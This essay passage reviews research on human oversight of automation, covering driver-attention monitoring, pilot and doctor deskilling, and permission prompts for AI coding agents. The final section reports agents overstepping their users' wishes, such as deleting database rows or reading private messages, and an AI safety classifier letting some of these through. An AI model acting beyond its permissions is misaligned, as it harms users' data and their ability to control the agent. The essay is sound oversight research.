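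A driver may never learn this from experience. If failures come at random, about three in four drivers would use this car for 300 hours without seeing it miss a hazard. The driver may also consider only the harm to themselves. In the two Ford crashes the NTSB investigated, both Ford drivers had minor injuries, and three people outside their cars died.

### Better automation and worse failures

People may pay less attention as machines do more, which could leave them least prepared when the most capable automation fails. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey (2014) looked for this trade-off in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked automation by how much of the work it did, from gathering information, through interpreting it and recommending an action, to carrying the action out. When the automation worked, having more of it improved people's results and reduced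 their workload. When it failed, people with more automation generally did worse, and they knew less about what was going on.

The harm was most likely when automation went from informing people to choosing or carrying out an action. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Someone with an information display still has to decide what to do, so they have a reason to think about the situation. If the system decides, they can stop thinking about it without any immediate consequence. People who no longer do a task may also lose the skill to do it.

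Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) questioned whether the lumberjack effect holds outside simple laboratory tasks. They studied licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear plant control room and did not find the expected trade-offs. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test, because the effect concerns what happens when automation fails. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. Professional control room crews can learn of trouble from many instruments and from each other, while most participants in laboratory experiments work alone after an hour or two of training. The trade-off is best established for people like those participants, and a driver alone in a car resembles them more than a nuclear crew does.

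In cars, the benefit of automation is uncertain even while it works. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has compared cars that have partial automation with cars from the same makers that have only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. Mueller reports in *Advanced driver assistance* that the institute's analysis of police-reported crashes found no additional reduction in crashes from partial automation.

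### Alerts that ask for attention

Car makers try to keep drivers watching the road by monitoring them and alerting them when their attention seems to have lapsed. Researchers call these alerts attention reminders. They are meant to keep the driver ready for a hazard rather than to point out a particular one.

Cars infer a driver's attention from behavior they can measure. Some use a sensor in the steering column that detects the driver's slight turns of the wheel. This is weak evidence of attention, as a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, showed in 2016. The driver had used Autopilot, the car's partial automation, for 37 minutes of the trip, and the NTSB found that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Other cars use a camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes, which at least shows where the driver is looking.

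The Fords in the Philadelphia and San Antonio crashes had such a camera. They were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise 1.0, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. If a driver looked away from the road for five seconds straight, the car showed a message on the instrument panel, usually with a chime. If the driver was already looking at the panel, the chime came only after another three seconds. If the driver still didn't look up, the car gave a continuous sound and a vibration, then slowed to about 6 mph or stopped.

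The timer reset whenever the camera detected a look at the road, even one of 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look at a screen for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for the whole journey without getting an alert, while watching the road about 4% of the time.

### The last five seconds in San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving one of these cars at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise switched on. He was following directions to a charging station. An old Honda was stopped in his lane. A driver ahead of him saw it in time and changed lanes. The man's Ford hit the Honda without braking or steering, and the Honda's driver died.

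The monitoring system had recorded where the Ford driver looked in the last five seconds:

| Looking at | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 47 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 33 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He looked ahead for one second in total, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. Each of these looks reset the timer, so the system gave no distraction alert and classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Each of his looks at the screen was also shorter than the two-second maximum that US design guidelines for in-car screens recommend for a single glance.

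The car had given two distraction alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for at least five seconds. The NTSB calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road. Both alerts must have gotten him to look up, because the timer could restart only after he did. Yet within three seconds of the second alert, he had returned to the pattern of looking away that ended with the crash.

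"I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told the police. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road and didn't remember any alerts. He may have believed this, since he had looked at the road three times in five seconds. A driver needs more than a few tenths of a second to notice that a dark shape at night is a car and that it isn't moving.

It's not known whether the car's separate collision warning sounded, because the module that should have recorded it saved no data from the crash. The automatic emergency brakes were switched on but did not activate.

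In Philadelphia, the camera had a different blind spot. The system recorded that the driver was looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact, but a picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators sat a man in the same position in an identical car and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded that he was looking at the road, because the phone was in the same direction as the road and the camera, mounted below the phone, could not see it.

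### The board's findings and Ford's reply

The NTSB concluded that the San Antonio driver had enough opportunity to see and avoid the Honda. It gave the probable cause as the driver's distraction, likely by the navigation system, due to relying too much on the automation. The Ford's failure to detect and respond to the stopped car contributed, as did the Honda's position in the middle of the motorway. The investigators did not think either Ford driver was unfamiliar with the system, so more instruction about its limits would probably not have helped much.

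They did fault the monitoring, and compared it with what Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, requires for its top ratings:

| | BlueCruise 1.0 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | No alert | Detected at 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

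Under a rule that added up short looks away from the road, the San Antonio driver would probably have got another alert, unless he had looked ahead for two full seconds in between. Nobody can say whether that alert would have saved the Honda's driver. The San Antonio driver had already ignored the purpose of two alerts, but another one a few seconds before the crash might have made him look up for long enough.

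The NTSB also faulted BlueCruise for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using it and set the speed-limiting cruise control to as much as 20 mph over the limit. But it credited Ford with measures it had urged on other car makers, such as using a camera and restricting hands-free driving to mapped motorways.

In letters sent in April 2026, the NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations. It asked Ford to detect repeated short distractions, to distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it, and to time alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to limit speeding. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to require similar monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, and to require these cars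 to record their alerts and report serious crashes to the manufacturer. Ford had learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks late, from the driver's post on an online forum. Finally, the NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds.

Ford replied in a statement to the motoring website CarPro, published in *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* (2026). Ford said that the investigation had "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that it would seriously consider the recommendations. It also called alcohol impairment a key factor in both crashes. The Ford driver in Philadelphia was impaired, but in San Antonio the drunk driver was the Honda's. The police found no sign that the Ford driver in San Antonio had been drinking, and the NTSB ruled out intoxication.

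Ford's point about defects is fair, since the timer worked as Ford had designed it, but the board was criticizing the design. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise by autumn 2026. That total helps explain why an individual driver might stop expecting the car to miss something.

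### How drivers learn the timing

To study responses to attention reminders, researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation and filmed them for a month (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*). The cars checked drivers' attention using only the steering sensor. The first reminder silently showed a small picture of hands on a wheel and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver didn't turn the wheel slightly or use certain controls, the car added beeps. Finally it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

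The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and got 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. In 98% of cases they responded before the reminder escalated. The rates changed over the month:

| Week | First reminders only, per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders, per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

By the fourth week, drivers were getting 26% more first reminders but 64% fewer escalated ones. They had learned how long they could ignore the reminders before they became unpleasant. Driving with both hands off the wheel around the time of a first reminder rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. Drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. In 126 cases, a driver stopped the reminder by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

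Many of the reminders were also false alarms from the driver's point of view. In about half of the cases that the researchers could judge from the video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. This teaches drivers that the reminder means they should jiggle the wheel. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president says that people will nudge the wheel if they learn that this is what paying attention means.

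The study is also the best evidence here that escalation works. Drivers responded to first reminders about half a second faster after the first week, and lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last. Mueller, the study's lead author, concludes that escalating reminders that use several senses are very effective at changing drivers' behavior. Data from a larger fleet also support this. In 5,829 cars with General Motors' Super Cruise, which monitors the driver with a camera, drivers received reminders in about half of the periods of use and responded to 90% of the reminders before they escalated.

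But only four of the 14 Tesla drivers had any lockouts, and one of them had 12 of the 16, so the decline mostly reflects one person. The study had no comparison group whose reminders never escalated, so it can't separate the effect of escalation from that of drivers growing used to the car. It also measured only how drivers responded to the reminders. Drivers will nudge the wheel more often if the car rewards it, and the study didn't test whether they would have noticed a stopped car.

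Another IIHS study followed 29 people for four weeks as they drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. *Drivers quickly learn* reports that they ate, groomed themselves or used their phones more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* found that two of the three groups did this more in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group drove after Volvo had updated the steering and the attention reminders. Their distraction didn't increase, but it was high from the start, at more than 30% of the time they used the system. The researchers had also begun recruiting people who drove more on motorways, so they could not say whether the update made any difference.

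Reminders vary a good deal between car makers. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that many systems gave reminders too late or too weakly to rouse a driver whose mind was wandering. A camera with stricter timing, like the one Euro NCAP's rules call for, would close some of the gaps that the Tesla and Ford drivers found. But it would still measure only where drivers look, and drivers on a test track have hit an obstacle while looking straight at it.

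Giving drivers a reason to stay involved can also reduce the need for reminders. Some systems let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey in which owners of cars with such systems were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in tricky situations. Surveys record what people say they would do, and owners who like to steer may be more likely to choose these cars. But the finding fits the laboratory results, in which people were most likely to miss a failure when the machine had taken over the task and something else needed their attention.

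## Losing the skill to step in

A person who notices a failure in time still has to know how to deal with it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation weakens this ability in the people who will need it. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants, where engineers automated the tasks they knew how to automate and left the rest to the operators. The operators therefore still had to handle the hardest cases, but without the routine work that had kept them in practice.

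When experienced operators change a setting by hand, they make few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overcorrect, so the process swings above and below the target. Bainbridge pointed out that a former expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. They will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator takes over, so the job requires more skill than normal running does.

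Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to see what the process was doing, which nobody can do before an emergency. Her final irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

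Her argument covers two problems that researchers now separate. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that someone once had. Never-skilling, a term that *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) traces to medical education, happens when beginners rely on AI from the start and never acquire the skill. Recent experiments suggest that people may also keep the skill but try less because they have come to expect help. The difference matters because practice may restore a lost skill, while a beginner has to learn it for the first time and someone who has stopped trying may only need a reason to try.

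### Pilots without their automation

Airline pilots are a good group for studying deskilling because most learned to fly by hand before automation took over much of the work. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and picturing where the aircraft was.

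In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same pattern in pilots who flew regularly but with automation. The 16 participants flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines and had averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. In a simulator, each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing at an airport new to most of them, while the researchers switched off different parts of the automation.

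The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot which way to steer) turned off. When the pilots flew the arrival with both off, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 7 of 48 occasions, compared with 4 of 48 with the autopilot on, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

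The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer. Only one made no significant errors. Seven misjudged the point at which they should have broken off the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Nearly all of them could still tune in a beacon and fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

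Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then made three instruments fail. The pilots almost always said that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was. Five pilots never compared a faulty altimeter with the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

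The experiment shows that these pilots were weak at these tasks but not how much skill they had lost, because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they mentally follow what the automation is doing. The correlation may also exist because daydreaming during the session caused mistakes.

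Hand-flying skills show more decline under a harder test. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009), a thesis that led to a 2010 journal article, reports a simulator study of 66 Boeing 737 pilots. They flew an approach and an aborted landing with one engine out and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Examiners rated 22% as tolerable but weak, although all the pilots had just passed their annual check.

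The number of approaches pilots had flown by hand in the past month, three on average, predicted how well they flew, but their total flying hours did not. Pilots with more recent practice held their speed more steadily. The correlation was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about 19% of the variation between pilots in how steadily they held their speed. Ebbatson compared recent practice with about 74 measures of flying and found a significant link with 12 of them, when chance alone would produce about four. But pilots who fly well may also choose to fly by hand more often, so the link does not prove that practice made them better.

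*Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a similar result from a larger sample of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, who flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice again predicted performance better than total experience. These results are compatible with Casner and colleagues' findings because Casner's team counted only errors large enough to matter in service. The other two studies also measured small deviations, which a rusty pilot can make and still fly safely on an ordinary day.

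### Colonoscopies after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems for computer-aided detection mark suspicious spots on the screen live. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

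Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured this rate when doctors who had begun using AI worked without it. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −10.5 to −1.6 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

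If the rate had stayed the same, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could also explain the drop. The review mentions seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the patients. Changes in the patients would have had to be large to explain the whole drop. For example, if half of the people returning for a check after earlier growths have an adenoma, and a fifth of everyone else does, the share of returning patients would have had to fall from 28% to 8%. The drop also remained after statistical adjustment for recorded differences.

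The confidence interval may also be too narrow. It matches the result of a simple formula that treats all 1,443 colonoscopies as independent, but only 19 doctors performed them. If a few of those doctors were unusually tired or rushed in the later months, the results of their colonoscopies would have worsened together.

Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still performed an average of 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the later period. They may instead have changed how they looked at the screen. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less when the AI was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marker might also search less widely when the AI is off, much as people check automation less once it has worked well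 for a while.

Pedersen and colleagues ran a trial that could separate a temporary habit from a lasting loss. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
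| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided work got worse.

However, the Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors gained experience during the trial, with an average of about 17 months between their first and last phases, which could have hidden some deskilling. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

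*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed doctors' learning curves for three years at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates got better at unaided work, while those who started with low rates stayed about the same. As in Norway, ordinary learning over such a long period could have masked a loss of skill.

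A published reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that, in the Japanese data, doctors found large adenomas and cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones, as wrongly placed frames did with the airport screeners. Alternatively, sicker patients may have ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching. Either way, the result concerns what happens while the AI is on, and a doctor could be distracted by it without losing any skill.

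Training with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a short-term drop in unaided detection plausible, but they give no good evidence of a permanent one.

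### Learning to program with an assistant

Never-skilling is easier to study by experiment, because researchers can give people something new to learn and decide at random who gets help. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half were allowed to use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

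The researchers had to abandon their first recruitment platform, because a quarter to a third of the people they had told not to use AI used it anyway. In the main study, they checked screen recordings.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could have been chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to catch an AI's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

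The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
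| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the top three averaged about 33%. This suggests that using AI doesn't have to prevent learning. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

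People took the quiz right after a single short session, so it shows that they learned less that day but not whether they would have caught up later. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which require less thought about what to ask, but they did not test one.

A supervisor can't easily tell from finished work which programmers are learning. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that two people can produce the same AI-assisted output even if one uses AI to support practice and the other uses it to replace practice. Yao's data suggest that supervised contests that ban AI tend to select programmers who still practise.

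### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested people on skills they already had. In three experiments with a total of 1,222 people, the researchers randomly gave about half of them an AI assistant while they worked on fraction problems or reading questions. The assistant would give the answer to anyone who asked. After about ten minutes it disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided. They could skip any problem, and the researchers had told those doing fractions that wrong answers carried no penalty.

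| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could reach this cutoff by copying the AI's answers. As a result, the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

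Fifteen minutes is probably too short for adults to forget how to subtract fractions, so the gap in solved problems must come partly from practice that the AI group missed and partly from lower effort. In each experiment, the AI group's extra skipping was about half as large as that gap, although some people would have got the skipped problems wrong anyway.

In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems given without AI. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The 37 who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%, more than the group that never had AI. The assistant can't have taught them anything if they didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints. *How AI Assistance Affects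 Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed.

The participants earned a flat fee and lost nothing by giving up. A pilot whose autopilot fails has a strong reason to keep trying, so the loss of persistence may matter less in an emergency than during the hours of dull practice that prepare someone for one.

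### How long a loss lasts, and what practice prevents it

Very few of these studies measured how long a loss lasts. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of taking the AI away, as did Shen and Tamkin. The Polish study covered three months in which the doctors were still using AI, and the Norwegian trial found no significant loss after the AI was removed. The clearest evidence that skill fades over months comes from the 1971 experiment, whose pilots had stopped flying altogether. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that controlled experiments often find flat or reduced ability after AI help, but that nobody has shown that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

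There is even less evidence on practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that isn't possible, giving them time in a simulator. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice in navigation and fault-finding. Neither tested a schedule, and none of the studies of pilots or doctors assigned people at random to practise more or less often. Ebbatson's results suggest that a month is a sensible period for counting a pilot's practice, but they don't show how many approaches are enough. Existing rules allow for the difference between handling and thinking. As Casner and colleagues describe them, a pilot may still fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but loses the right to fly on instruments after only six months.

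The right interval probably depends on the task. Boet and colleagues (2011) reported that people remembered how to perform a complex medical procedure for at least a year after one session in a realistic simulator. But a fixed procedure is easier to rehearse than the diagnosis of an unfamiliar fault. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, the seven pilots whose airline training included puzzling instrument readings handled the three failures no better than the other pilots, perhaps because such training tends to repeat a few familiar faults.

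Bainbridge anticipated this difficulty. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching operators general strategies for working out what is wrong. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then kept them in the system to provide intelligence.

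## Approving the actions of AI agents

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work by itself. It reads and edits files, runs commands and checks the results, often for many steps in a row. Some steps could delete data or send it to the wrong place, so many agents stop before a risky step and show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or reject that step. The agent can usually wait for an answer, so the main difficulty is the number of prompts, nearly all of them about harmless actions.

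Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers had to answer dozens or hundreds of these requests every day. At ten seconds each, 200 requests take more than half an hour. Users could tell the agent not to ask again about a kind of command, or switch the requests off. A developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) felt that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

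An approval prompt usually shows the text of a command, which may reveal little about what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; a few involved both. These reports can't show how often prompts fail, because they leave out the times when nothing went wrong.

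### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command among routine ones. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

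Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain this decline, as could the tendency to overlook things that seldom appear. Testers may also have reasonably concluded after 50 harmless prompts that the next one would be harmless. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people. Unless the timing was random, the testers who saw the command late may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

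Anthropic also ran the same commands through the classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode". The classifier is a separate AI model that compares an action with the user's request and with a list of things the agent shouldn't do, then allows or blocks it. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, and did equally well in short and long sessions.

This classifier probably doesn't block almost everything, which is one way a classifier could score highly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from the company's staff. In that version, a quick check tuned to flag anything doubtful first flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check then cleared most of them.

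The slower check also cleared some dangerous actions. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% after the quick check to 17% after both. With so few cases, the true figure after both checks could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it.

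### Adding a person to the classifier

The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Together with the other published totals, this gives the full result:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone would have stopped 937 commands, or 89.0%. Adding a person who reviewed every action and could also stop commands would have stopped 6 more, raising the share by about half a percentage point to 89.6%.

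People were also worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed. They rejected only six of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably harder for both people and the classifier to recognise.

These results don't measure how well a person would do if they saw only the actions that the classifier flagged. That person could correct false alarms but would never see the 116 commands the classifier allowed, so the person and the classifier together could stop at most 937. If the person rejected only 15% of the flagged commands, as the testers did, they would stop 137 and let the other 800 through.

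There are good reasons to expect them to reject more than 15%, though. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier flags 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would flag 89 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. The person would see about 489 prompts instead of 100,000, and 18% of them would be about dangerous actions instead of 0.1%. The person would also know that each action had already been flagged as suspicious.

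The closest experiment found no such improvement. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group of 34 people approved or rejected all 18 actions. Another group of 44 saw only the ten that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven unrequested ones. The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and the second blocked 53.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

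However, Yan's participants had little to gain from a filter. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone, and unrequested actions were common even without the filter. Some of these actions were also harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in both groups allowed. A fair test would need hundreds of prompts, with very few for dangerous actions.

A third group of 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked.

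### The case against manual approval

Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, and will know better which files matter. But people who know they are being evaluated may also try harder than usual, so the 13.6% could be too high or too low for ordinary work. The comparison with the classifier is more reliable because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, although Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% could change a lot with a different selection.

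Anthropic also cites the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users as evidence that people approve prompts without thinking. Like a high override rate in a hospital, this shows little by itself, as the company partly acknowledges. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who rejects all the dangerous actions and no others will still approve 99.9%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual actions. They may read plans more closely because plans are in ordinary language and come at a natural break. Plans may also be wrong more often, or users may reject an acceptable plan because they have thought of a better one. The difference shows that users don't automatically approve everything the agent proposes.

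Users' settings are better evidence that they find permission prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. A classifier adds a check to those sessions, which previously had none.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a working company database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

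Users chose their own mode, so this difference may come from the work they were doing. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes by hand, and some customers do. If the riskiest work goes to manual approval, more harm will occur there even if the reviewers are careful. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose that ten sessions in every 100,000 do serious harm in either mode, and that the safety systems flag all ten. If they flag 159 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 417 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, then 6.3% and 2.4% of the flagged sessions will be harmful, although the two modes are equally safe.

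There is strong evidence that the classifier is better than someone clicking through a long series of prompts, but much less evidence on how it compares with someone who carefully reviews a few important actions. Anthropic made this distinction when it introduced auto mode, warning that the feature was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

### The new default

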